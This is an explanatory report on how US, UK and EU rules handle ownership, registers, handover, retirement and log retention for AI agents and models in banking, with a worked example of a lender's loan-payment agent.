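The framework covers much more of what a successor would need for an agent than SR 26-2 does. It suggests an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, status, monitoring and back-up arrangements, much like the agent registers discussed in UK finance. A bank may also record, in testable terms, what a system is and is not meant to do. If an agent acts outside its approved purpose, the bank may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory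 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the inventory may cover a system's provenance and that senior managers may identify accountable executives.

In the framework, the OCC (2026) bases risk on consequences rather than technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. However, SR 26-2's definition of a model usually excludes software that applies fixed rules, so it may not cover such an agent.

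National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that human reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and time to reject or stop what a system is doing. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including inputs, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. It adds that a bank remains accountable when the AI is inside a vendor's product, even if the vendor gets it from a company that has no contract with the bank.

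The OCC's framework is not compulsory. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it. It also does not bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, but it does not name the tool or the person.

### Whether the files help a successor

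The agencies say they based SR 26-2 on supervisory experience and industry feedback. They cite no study of whether documentation helps banks keep models working after staff leave, and give no figures on failures that better documentation could have prevented. The trade group's praise for the 2011 guidance is informed opinion rather than measurement. Examination findings are generally confidential, so outsiders can't easily compare well-documented models with poorly documented ones.

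The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is a warning against judging such a system by the number of issues it tracks. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* summarises an October 2026 speech in which Bowman said supervisors had issued 54 formal findings to the bank since 2019. None addressed the interest-rate and liquidity risks central to its failure, although supervisors had known about them for at least nine months. She blamed this partly on uncertainty about who had the authority to decide.

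Those findings covered the whole bank, not its model files, so they do not show whether model documentation works. But a model inventory can fail in the same way if staff close dozens of minor recommendations and leave the important one open because nobody has the authority to act on it.

A bank could test its documentation with fairly little effort by giving a model's file to an analyst who has never worked on the model. The analyst would try to reproduce last quarter's estimates, explain each open exception and say who can close it. Any question the analyst has to take to the original developer points to something missing from the file, which the bank can add while the developer still works there.

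## Registers of AI agents and the transfer of ownership when people leave

A credit model that nobody looks after gives increasingly poor estimates, and a neglected AI agent can also go on sending emails, changing accounts and spending money. On 19 October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published examples of good and bad ways firms manage such systems. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test new systems. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents so they can monitor and manage them.

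### What the FCA expects and what it found wanting

The FCA's publication creates no new requirements. Its examples, including 20 short case studies, are illustrative and do not prescribe a single approach, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Each firm therefore has to decide what to record about an agent. The examples apply to AI that a firm builds, buys or receives as part of another system, so a register that lists only the firm's own projects would be incomplete.

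The FCA relies on its existing rules for AI and does not plan extra regulations. It intends to update the examples as the technology changes, and it edited the page on 1 December. A firm that bases a decision on the examples should keep a copy of the version it used.

Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains how the FCA divides oversight. The board sets the firm's AI strategy and risk appetite. Senior managers answer for AI in their parts of the business and own the risks from design onwards. Compliance, risk and audit staff need enough expertise to challenge a system and enough authority to intervene. The firm should also be able to explain who oversees a system day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it, often two different people, either of whom can leave.

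National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, and that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance. The FCA's use of "some" and "many" reflects its impressions as a supervisor, not measured rates for the sector.

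### How the Senior Managers regime attaches responsibility

The FCA can rely on existing rules partly because UK law already ties responsibility in financial firms to named people. Parliament created the Senior Managers regime after the 2008 financial crisis. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other firms the FCA regulates since 2019. Anyone taking on a role it covers, such as chief executive, needs a regulator's approval first, and the firm must state in writing what that person is responsible for.

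If a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the FCA can act against the manager personally, but it must show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. On 24 November 2026 the FCA applied this standard to agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks of AI in their area, oversee it effectively and make sure that staff can escalate problems. The FCA can impose fines, issue public censures, prosecute and ban people from regulated work. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* notes that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when a supplier built the system.

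The regime also requires banks and the larger or more complex firms to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information that person could reasonably expect to need. Under FCA guidance, this should include opinions and priorities as well as facts. For example, a warning that an agent often misreads joint accounts would help a successor more than a list of the agent's settings.

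Most people who run an agent day to day are not senior managers, so the handover rule does not apply when they leave. The senior manager above them still has to oversee the area, but the firm decides how the junior owner hands over.

This is unlikely to change soon. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 report on AI in retail finance, predicts that financial services will become continuous and delegated to AI. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the regime will nevertheless stay as it is, although the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

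### A register entry and the agent's credentials

Suppose a UK lender has an agent that answers borrowers who ask to delay a loan payment. Its entry in the agent register might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer requests to delay a payment |
| Identity | The agent's own account, number A-0217 |
| Permissions | Read loan accounts, move a due date by up to 30 days, send email |
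| Credentials | Where the lender stores the keys and when they expire |
| Standing instruction | Refer anyone who mentions illness to a person |
| Owner | Head of the arrears team, since 1 June last year |
| Senior manager | Chief operating officer |
| Systems that use its output | The weekly cash forecast |
| Status | Active, next review in May |

The identity links the register entry to the agent's permissions. The agent signs in to the loan system as A-0217, and the system stores the permissions for that account. The credentials are keys or tokens that prove a request comes from A-0217. The register should record where the credentials are stored but not contain them, because otherwise anyone who can read the register could act as the agent.

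An investigator who finds the agent ID A-0217 in a log can use the register to look up the agent and the person who owned it on the date of the entry. An engineer can use the register to find which account to block. Neither works if the agent uses an employee's account, because the log then shows the employee's name for everything the agent did. When the employee leaves, IT must either close the account, which stops the agent, or leave a former employee's access open.

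Financial firms have no common standard for such identities yet. In an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer announced work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents in finance (Rusu, 2026). The framework is meant to cover an agent's identity, the authority people delegate to it, how it carries out actions and who is accountable.

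### One departure, step by step

On 2 March the head of the arrears team resigns, with 31 March as the last working day.

When the personnel department records the owner's resignation, IT searches the register and finds the payment agent. IT also searches for keys and scheduled jobs that the owner created, and finds a second, unregistered agent. This agent emails the team a list of overdue cases every morning from the owner's account.

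The chief operating officer proposes the deputy head of the team as the agent's next owner, and the deputy spends two afternoons with the current owner before accepting. They discuss why the limit is 30 days, what the agent gets wrong and which problems are still open. The register lists the deputy as owner from 16 March and keeps the previous owner's name with an end date. If the new name replaced the old one, anyone tracing a complaint about a February decision would be led to the deputy, who had nothing to do with it.

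The agent's limit for moving a due date is 30 days in the register but 90 days in the loan system. The owner had obtained the higher limit for borrowers affected by winter floods, and the approval expired on 31 January. An engineer resets the limit to 30 days, moves the morning email to its own account, and replaces the payment agent's keys in case the departing owner has copies. The weekly cash forecast then fails because it had been using the same keys to read loan accounts, so it gets its own identity too.

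The agent has 46 open requests. Of these, 35 are routine, and two have scheduled emails that promise an answer by 3 April. The other nine come from borrowers who mentioned illness. The agent was correct to refer these nine, but it sent them to the owner's personal mailbox, which IT will close on 31 March. The deputy takes over the nine cases and directs future referrals to a mailbox the whole team can read.

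To decide whether the agent should continue, the deputy checks a random 50 of its 1,200 decisions from the past quarter and finds two wrong. That is 4 per cent, but the sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per cent, or about 6 to 164 decisions. Both mistakes involved borrowers with more than one loan, so the deputy gives those borrowers to staff and lets the agent continue with the rest. For two weeks the agent may only draft replies for a person to approve, while the deputy checks more of the old decisions. Stopping the agent would have been safer if the errors had followed no pattern, or if staff had been too busy to read the drafts properly.

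The two-week limit matters because the FCA warns against relying too much on human review. Lewis Silkin explains that manual checks can give false comfort while the underlying fault remains, and can turn into box-ticking.

### Agents without owners

This handover had four weeks and a willing successor. Sometimes an owner leaves the same day, or a reorganisation abolishes the post.

Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its software for managing accounts and access, distinguishes an agent's owner, who looks after the technical settings, from its sponsor, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. When a sponsor leaves, Entra by default transfers the sponsorship to that person's manager. This description of the product is not evidence that its customers have fewer abandoned agents.

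Automatic transfer keeps the register from naming a former employee, but it does not pass on what that person knew. At the lender, the chief operating officer would have become the sponsor without learning about the expired flood approval or the nine borrowers waiting for an answer. The agent that sent the morning list had no sponsor on record, so there would have been no sponsorship to transfer.

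A firm can treat the transfer as temporary and give the manager, say, 30 days to accept the agent, find another owner or stop it. The firm should decide in advance what happens if the manager does nothing. It can safely suspend an agent that writes meeting notes, but suspending the payment agent would leave people in financial difficulty without a reply. The firm could instead restrict the payment agent to drafting replies and send the drafts to a team.

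Firms will also need someone to notice when an agent fails. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Customers are unlikely to complain about a near miss because it does no harm, so an agent without an owner could have several before anyone noticed.

### Retiring an agent

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA describes a life cycle that runs from defining an AI system's scope to decommissioning the system. A firm using AI does not always choose when decommissioning happens. National Law Review mentions one that had to redesign a product built around a single model when that model was retired.

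Suppose the lender replaces its payment agent a year after the handover. Switching off the agent's software leaves several things behind:

| What remains | What can go wrong | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and tokens | Anyone who holds a copy can still act as A-0217 | Revokes them and blocks the account |
| Scheduled jobs | An email goes out next month promising a reply that nobody will write | Cancels each job or gives it to the new agent |
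| Systems that use the output | The cash forecast keeps reading the agent's last file | Tells the forecast's owner and agrees a replacement |
| Records of past decisions | Staff delete them along with the agent's account | Moves them to an archive and names who can find them |

The forecast is the easiest to miss because it may not produce an error. If it reads a file of delayed payments that the agent used to update every Friday, the old file will still open, but the forecast will count any payment delayed since the last update as on time.

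The order of the steps also matters. The owner should first stop new requests from reaching the agent and deal with the open ones, then block the account without deleting it. Blocking does not always cancel existing tokens, which may keep working until they expire, so the owner should check the log for activity after the block. If a forgotten system depends on the account, it will fail within a few days or at the end of the month, and an engineer can restore access while fixing the problem. After that, the lender can delete the account.

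The register should keep a retired agent's entry, marked "retired" with the closing date. A borrower may dispute a decision years later, and an ID such as A-0217 in an old log is of little use if nobody can connect it to an agent, its instructions and its owner. The law may set a minimum period for keeping the records themselves. Somebody must also answer for the agent's old decisions, and this responsibility is better assigned to a post than to a named person, because the last owner may leave too.

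### What surveys show about ownership

The best survey evidence on UK finance comes from the Bank of England and the FCA, which have surveyed firms about AI four times. In the third survey, 75 per cent of firms used AI, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84 per cent had an accountable person for their AI framework. However, most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies, which can again make it hard to tell who is responsible (the problem of many hands).

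A firm can also have a person accountable for its AI framework without having an owner for each agent. One executive could be responsible for the firm's AI policy without knowing which agents the firm runs, and that firm could truthfully have answered yes.

The fourth survey, published on 26 October 2026, had 196 respondents, of which 86 per cent used AI. Legal 500 cautions that the respondents and questions had changed since 2024, and that most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Most owners in UK finance are therefore responsible for agents that recommend actions, and the sector has little experience of transferring ownership of more autonomous agents.

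Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that most firms had formal accountability structures, and that 94 per cent had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Controls were weaker after deployment, which is when changes of owner happen. Human approval and reviews before launch were common, but continuing monitoring and periodic review were much less so.

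These firms were describing themselves to their own regulators, so they had a reason to present their governance favourably. The weaknesses they admitted are therefore more credible than the policies they reported. The results also describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

Industry reports warrant more skepticism. In November the trade body UK Finance published one, written with support from the consulting firm PwC, that lists overseeing agents and strengthening accountability among six challenges for firms. The report may well be right, but consulting firms sell help with such problems, and a list of challenges does not show how common they are.

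### Blame without control

An owner who lacks the knowledge, time or power to intervene may simply be the person who gets blamed. International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026) makes this point about board members, who are often responsible for AI that they may be unable to understand or oversee. Below board level, Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* observes that accountability for AI systems, knowledge of them and access to their data are typically divided among departments such as technology, operations, compliance and risk. Naming one owner in a register does not by itself end this division or give that person the knowledge, time or power to intervene.

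The 2026 survey suggests that the problem is worst with systems bought from suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did for AI from suppliers. For the most important supplier systems, 81 per cent relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. More than half of the systems that firms rated as highly material came from suppliers.

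Defenders of named ownership can answer that managers have always been responsible for work they did not do and could not fully watch. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a November speech that neither delegation nor the risk that whoever receives the task will pursue something else is new. The law requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps, not to have perfect control. The FCA expects enough understanding to oversee and challenge the system, but not technical expertise. Removing the named owner would leave the knowledge just as scattered, with nobody responsible for bringing it together.

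This is a good answer to the claim that ownership is unfair in principle, but the comparison with managing people has limits. A manager can ask an employee why a borrower was refused and get an answer from someone who was there, while an agent's explanation may not give the real cause. It is also unclear how much a manager must do. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the FCA's October findings give little indication of what the regulator expects. A manager may therefore learn what counted as reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

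Whether ownership is fair depends on what the firm gives the owner. For a bought system, the owner needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes to the model, as the FCA recommends. They also need access to someone who can explain what those changes do. Any owner needs enough time as well. If checking an agent properly takes two hours a month, an owner with 40 agents needs 80 hours a month, about half of a full-time job.

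Giving someone the power to stop an agent is harder than recording it in the register. The deputy at the lender may have permission to switch off the payment agent, but doing so would cause immediate harm if nobody else can answer the borrowers. The deputy can realistically stop the agent only if the lender keeps enough trained staff to take over the requests, and it must pay for those staff even in months when nothing goes wrong.

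The owner should therefore be able to refuse the role, or accept it on stated conditions, and the firm should record the answer. If the deputy asks for two trained staff as a fallback and the chief operating officer says no, the register should name the chief operating officer as the owner of that risk.

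## The EU AI Act's rules on logs and documentation

The FCA lets each UK firm decide what to record about its AI agents. The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the systems it classes as high-risk. It lists documents that a supplier must keep for ten years and requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

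### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require an independent assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include recruitment, managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, education, biometrics, law enforcement and migration.

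A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. Before selling such a system, the supplier must still document its assessment that the risk is not significant. Credit scoring does not qualify for this exemption because it involves profiling people.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definitions that determine who must keep which records. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal activity. If a bank buys a scoring system, the bank is the deployer and the supplier is the provider. A bank that builds one for its own use is both.

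A deployer can also become the provider by making a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose.

### The duties in order

Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, changes over the system's lifetime, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

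Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

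A credit-scoring system has no such list, so the Act does not expressly require its log to name the model version or the employee who reviewed the case. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that the Act points towards a need to prove which version was running but does not define how. Such proof is harder when agents are involved. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures all of it. If one agent reads an applicant's payslips and another system produces the score, an investigator needs both logs and a way to match them.

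Article 18 requires the provider to keep certain documents, listed in activeMind.legal's *Article 18*, for ten years. That period starts when the system goes on the market or into service, so it can end while customers are still using the system.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, though a deployer may control very few logs if the supplier hosts the system. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that providers must give national authorities access to their logs on request.

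Providers and deployers also share responsibility for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand it, intervene and override it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Neither article sets how long to keep evidence that this oversight took place. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the duty to record events and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. For example, the entry "reviewed, 14:02" does not show whether the reviewer could see the applicant's income.

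Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review experience from the system's use after sale. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the ten-year retention period applies to it. The article sets no separate retention period for the data the monitoring produces.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the monitoring plan | Provider | 10 years from market launch or first service |
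| Documents on the provider's quality management | Provider | 10 years |
| Declaration that the system conforms to EU law | Provider | 10 years |
| Decisions by independent assessment bodies, and changes they approved | Provider, if such a body was involved | 10 years |
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | An appropriate period of at least 6 months |
| Evidence that someone reviewed a particular decision | Nobody specified | None, unless it is in the log |

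Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. Those that are providers also keep their technical documentation there.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start. The amended dates are in the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

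| Systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that will enforce the rules. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not plan for another extension.

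As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 11 to 26 described above therefore do not yet bind anyone. Article 72 is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone. It has formally applied since August 2026, but it has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply. Other parts of the Act are already in force, including its bans on certain practices and the documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models.

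The date a system first went on the market will matter for years, because the high-risk rules apply to systems marketed before the relevant deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union, this works by type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities' systems have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

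A bank could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without the Act requiring it to keep logs. Replacing the model might end the exemption, which gives the bank a reason to delay the replacement or describe it as maintenance. To judge whether a change was significant enough to end the exemption, an authority would have to know the earlier design. The Act does not require anyone to document an exempt system, so there may be no record of that design.

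### A refused loan, challenged after two years

Suppose a German bank buys a scoring system that first goes on the market in February 2028, after the rules have begun to apply. The bank runs the system on its own servers, so it controls the logs. In March an employee refuses a loan because the applicant's score is low. Six months later the supplier replaces the model. In March 2030 the applicant challenges the refusal, saying the system used an income figure from a previous job.

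| Date | What happens | What the Act requires to exist | What may be gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2028 | The system goes on the market | The supplier's documentation | Nothing |
| 1 March 2028 | The bank refuses the loan | The supplier's documentation and the bank's log of the case | Nothing, though the Act never required a note of the employee's reasons |
| 1 September 2028 | The supplier replaces the model | Updated documentation and the bank's logs from the past six months | The March log, if six months was an appropriate period |
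| 1 March 2030 | The applicant challenges the refusal | The supplier's documentation | The March log and the old model |
| 1 February 2038 | Ten years have passed since launch | Nothing for the original system | The supplier's documentation |

By the time of the challenge, the log may have been gone for 18 months. The supplier's documentation survives, but it describes how the system worked in general and doesn't record which income figure the system used for this applicant. Authorities can get access to the documentation, but the applicant can't.

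The bank would find it hard to defend deleting its logs after six months. That is only the minimum, and an appropriate period for a credit system should reflect how long people can contest its decisions. But the Act does not define "appropriate", and no court can have applied the duty yet. The Act also does not specify when the six months start, so the bank has to decide. The natural reading is that they run from when each log entry is created.

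The lists of documents do not include the model itself, so the supplier may delete the old one. Nobody could then rerun the application to see how the system would have scored it in March 2028. If replacing the model was a substantial modification, the Act treats the result as a new system, which needs its own assessment and starts another ten-year period. Otherwise, the supplier only has to update the existing documentation, including a description of the change. The Act does not expressly require the supplier to keep every superseded version.

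Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the refusal and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for asking and does not require the bank to keep the information it would need to answer. If the applicant complained of discrimination, a public body that protects fundamental rights could also ask the authority supervising the AI system for the documents, and that authority could request them from the bank or the supplier.

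Other laws may require the bank to keep more:

- Financial services law determines how the bank documents its lending, and the AI system's logs become part of that documentation.
- The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. A lender needs some record of the assessment to provide either.
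- In Germany, the ordinary limitation period is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant knew, or should have known, the basis for it. For a refusal in March 2028, it would run until at least the end of 2031.

A limitation period gives the bank a practical reason to keep the file, though it does not oblige the bank to do so. Without the file, the bank cannot show that it used the right income.

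### The pressure to delete

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and its articles on logs allow data protection law to override the six-month minimum. The Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* interprets the rules the same way. The GDPR sets no specific retention period, so the bank has to justify whatever period it chooses.

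There is a strong case for keeping logs only briefly when they concern people the bank has refused. These people have no continuing relationship with the bank, yet its logs may contain their income, debts and address. Each extra year increases the chance that someone will steal the data or find another use for it. Logs also record the work of the employees who review cases, and a manager could use them to monitor staff. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues more generally that record-keeping for accountability can cause harm that organisations need to deal with.

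The case for long retention is that some harms take time to appear. An applicant may learn of a wrong income figure only after a second lender refuses a loan, and discrimination may become visible only when thousands of decisions are compared. Short retention also favours the organisation that made the decision, since it holds the evidence and benefits from its loss. Regulators may need old records too. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office, which directly supervises some systems, impose fines up to five years after an infringement, ten times the minimum retention period for logs. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain documents, but it can't recover those they have already deleted.

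Both sides are right about different parts of the record. The applicant needs the income figure, the score and the reasons for the refusal, but probably not every message that passed between the bank's servers. The bank could set a separate period for each part:

| Part of the record | Period the bank might choose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full technical log | 12 months | Finding faults and answering early complaints |
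| Decision record for the case, with the data used, score, model version, reviewer and reasons | Until early 2032 | Claims that somebody files just before the end of 2031 |
| Anonymous statistics on approvals and errors | As long as the system is in use | Detecting bias and gradual changes |
| Anything relevant to an open dispute | Until the dispute ends | Evidence for both sides |

With this schedule, the bank would no longer have the full log in March 2030, but the decision record would show the income figure, and the applicant could compare it with a payslip. The bank should also limit who can open old decision records. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse an erasure request when it needs the data for legal claims, but this does not justify keeping all personal data indefinitely. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the records still count as personal data if someone can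 link the codes back to people, so the bank would still have duties under the GDPR.

Checks for discrimination are more difficult because they may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The Omnibus lets organisations use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. They must delete it when they have corrected the bias or when the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first, but their records must state why they needed the data. An auditor can then examine that reason after the data has been deleted. This is a sensible model for other records.

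### Changes of staff

Little in the Act deals directly with staff leaving. Its duties fall on organisations, so a supplier must still produce its documentation after the engineer who wrote it has left. Each EU country must also have rules to keep the documents available for the rest of the ten years if the supplier goes bankrupt or closes.

The supplier's files should also help its new staff. They have to include the reasons for design choices, the signed test reports and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Someone examining the refused loan in 2030 could find out who signed the tests in 2028, even if the signer had since left.

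The bank has fewer such duties. It must always have competent people overseeing the system, so it has to replace a reviewer who resigns. But the Act doesn't require the old reviewer to brief the new one, or the bank to keep a list of past reviewers. The UK's rules on handovers between senior managers are more demanding, though they cover fewer people. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training, but kept the separate requirement for competent overseers. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI knowledge, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The EU argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on small ones.

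*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that teams often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight, when they need to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, when to intervene and where to take a problem. It adds that many mid-sized companies have a retention policy but cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The only person who knows how to retrieve them may be an employee who is leaving.

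The Act's most detailed handover rule applies between companies. When another company becomes a system's provider, for instance by substantially modifying it, the original provider must supply adequate documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank could ask its own departing staff for the same three things, although the Act does not require this.

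### Standards and evidence of compliance

Article 12 leaves the contents of most logs to technical standards, which are late. A provider that follows a European standard will be legally presumed to comply, but only after the EU publishes a reference to that standard in its Official Journal. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) said in July that the postponement would give the standards committee time to publish.

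ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standards project on logging by AI systems. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links it to the Act's record-keeping duties and proposes that providers also keep a history of model versions and of the data behind them. That history would at least identify the model that scored the applicant in the refused loan example. However, the paper attributes the duty to keep logs to Article 18 instead of Article 19, so a company that relied on it might conclude that it had to keep personal data in logs for ten years. An international standard does not create the presumption of compliance by itself, since the EU first has to adopt and reference a European version.

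No study can yet measure compliance because the duties have not begun. IAPP's observations about missing evidence come from practice, give no figures and were made when companies still expected an August 2026 deadline. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to providers of credit-scoring systems.
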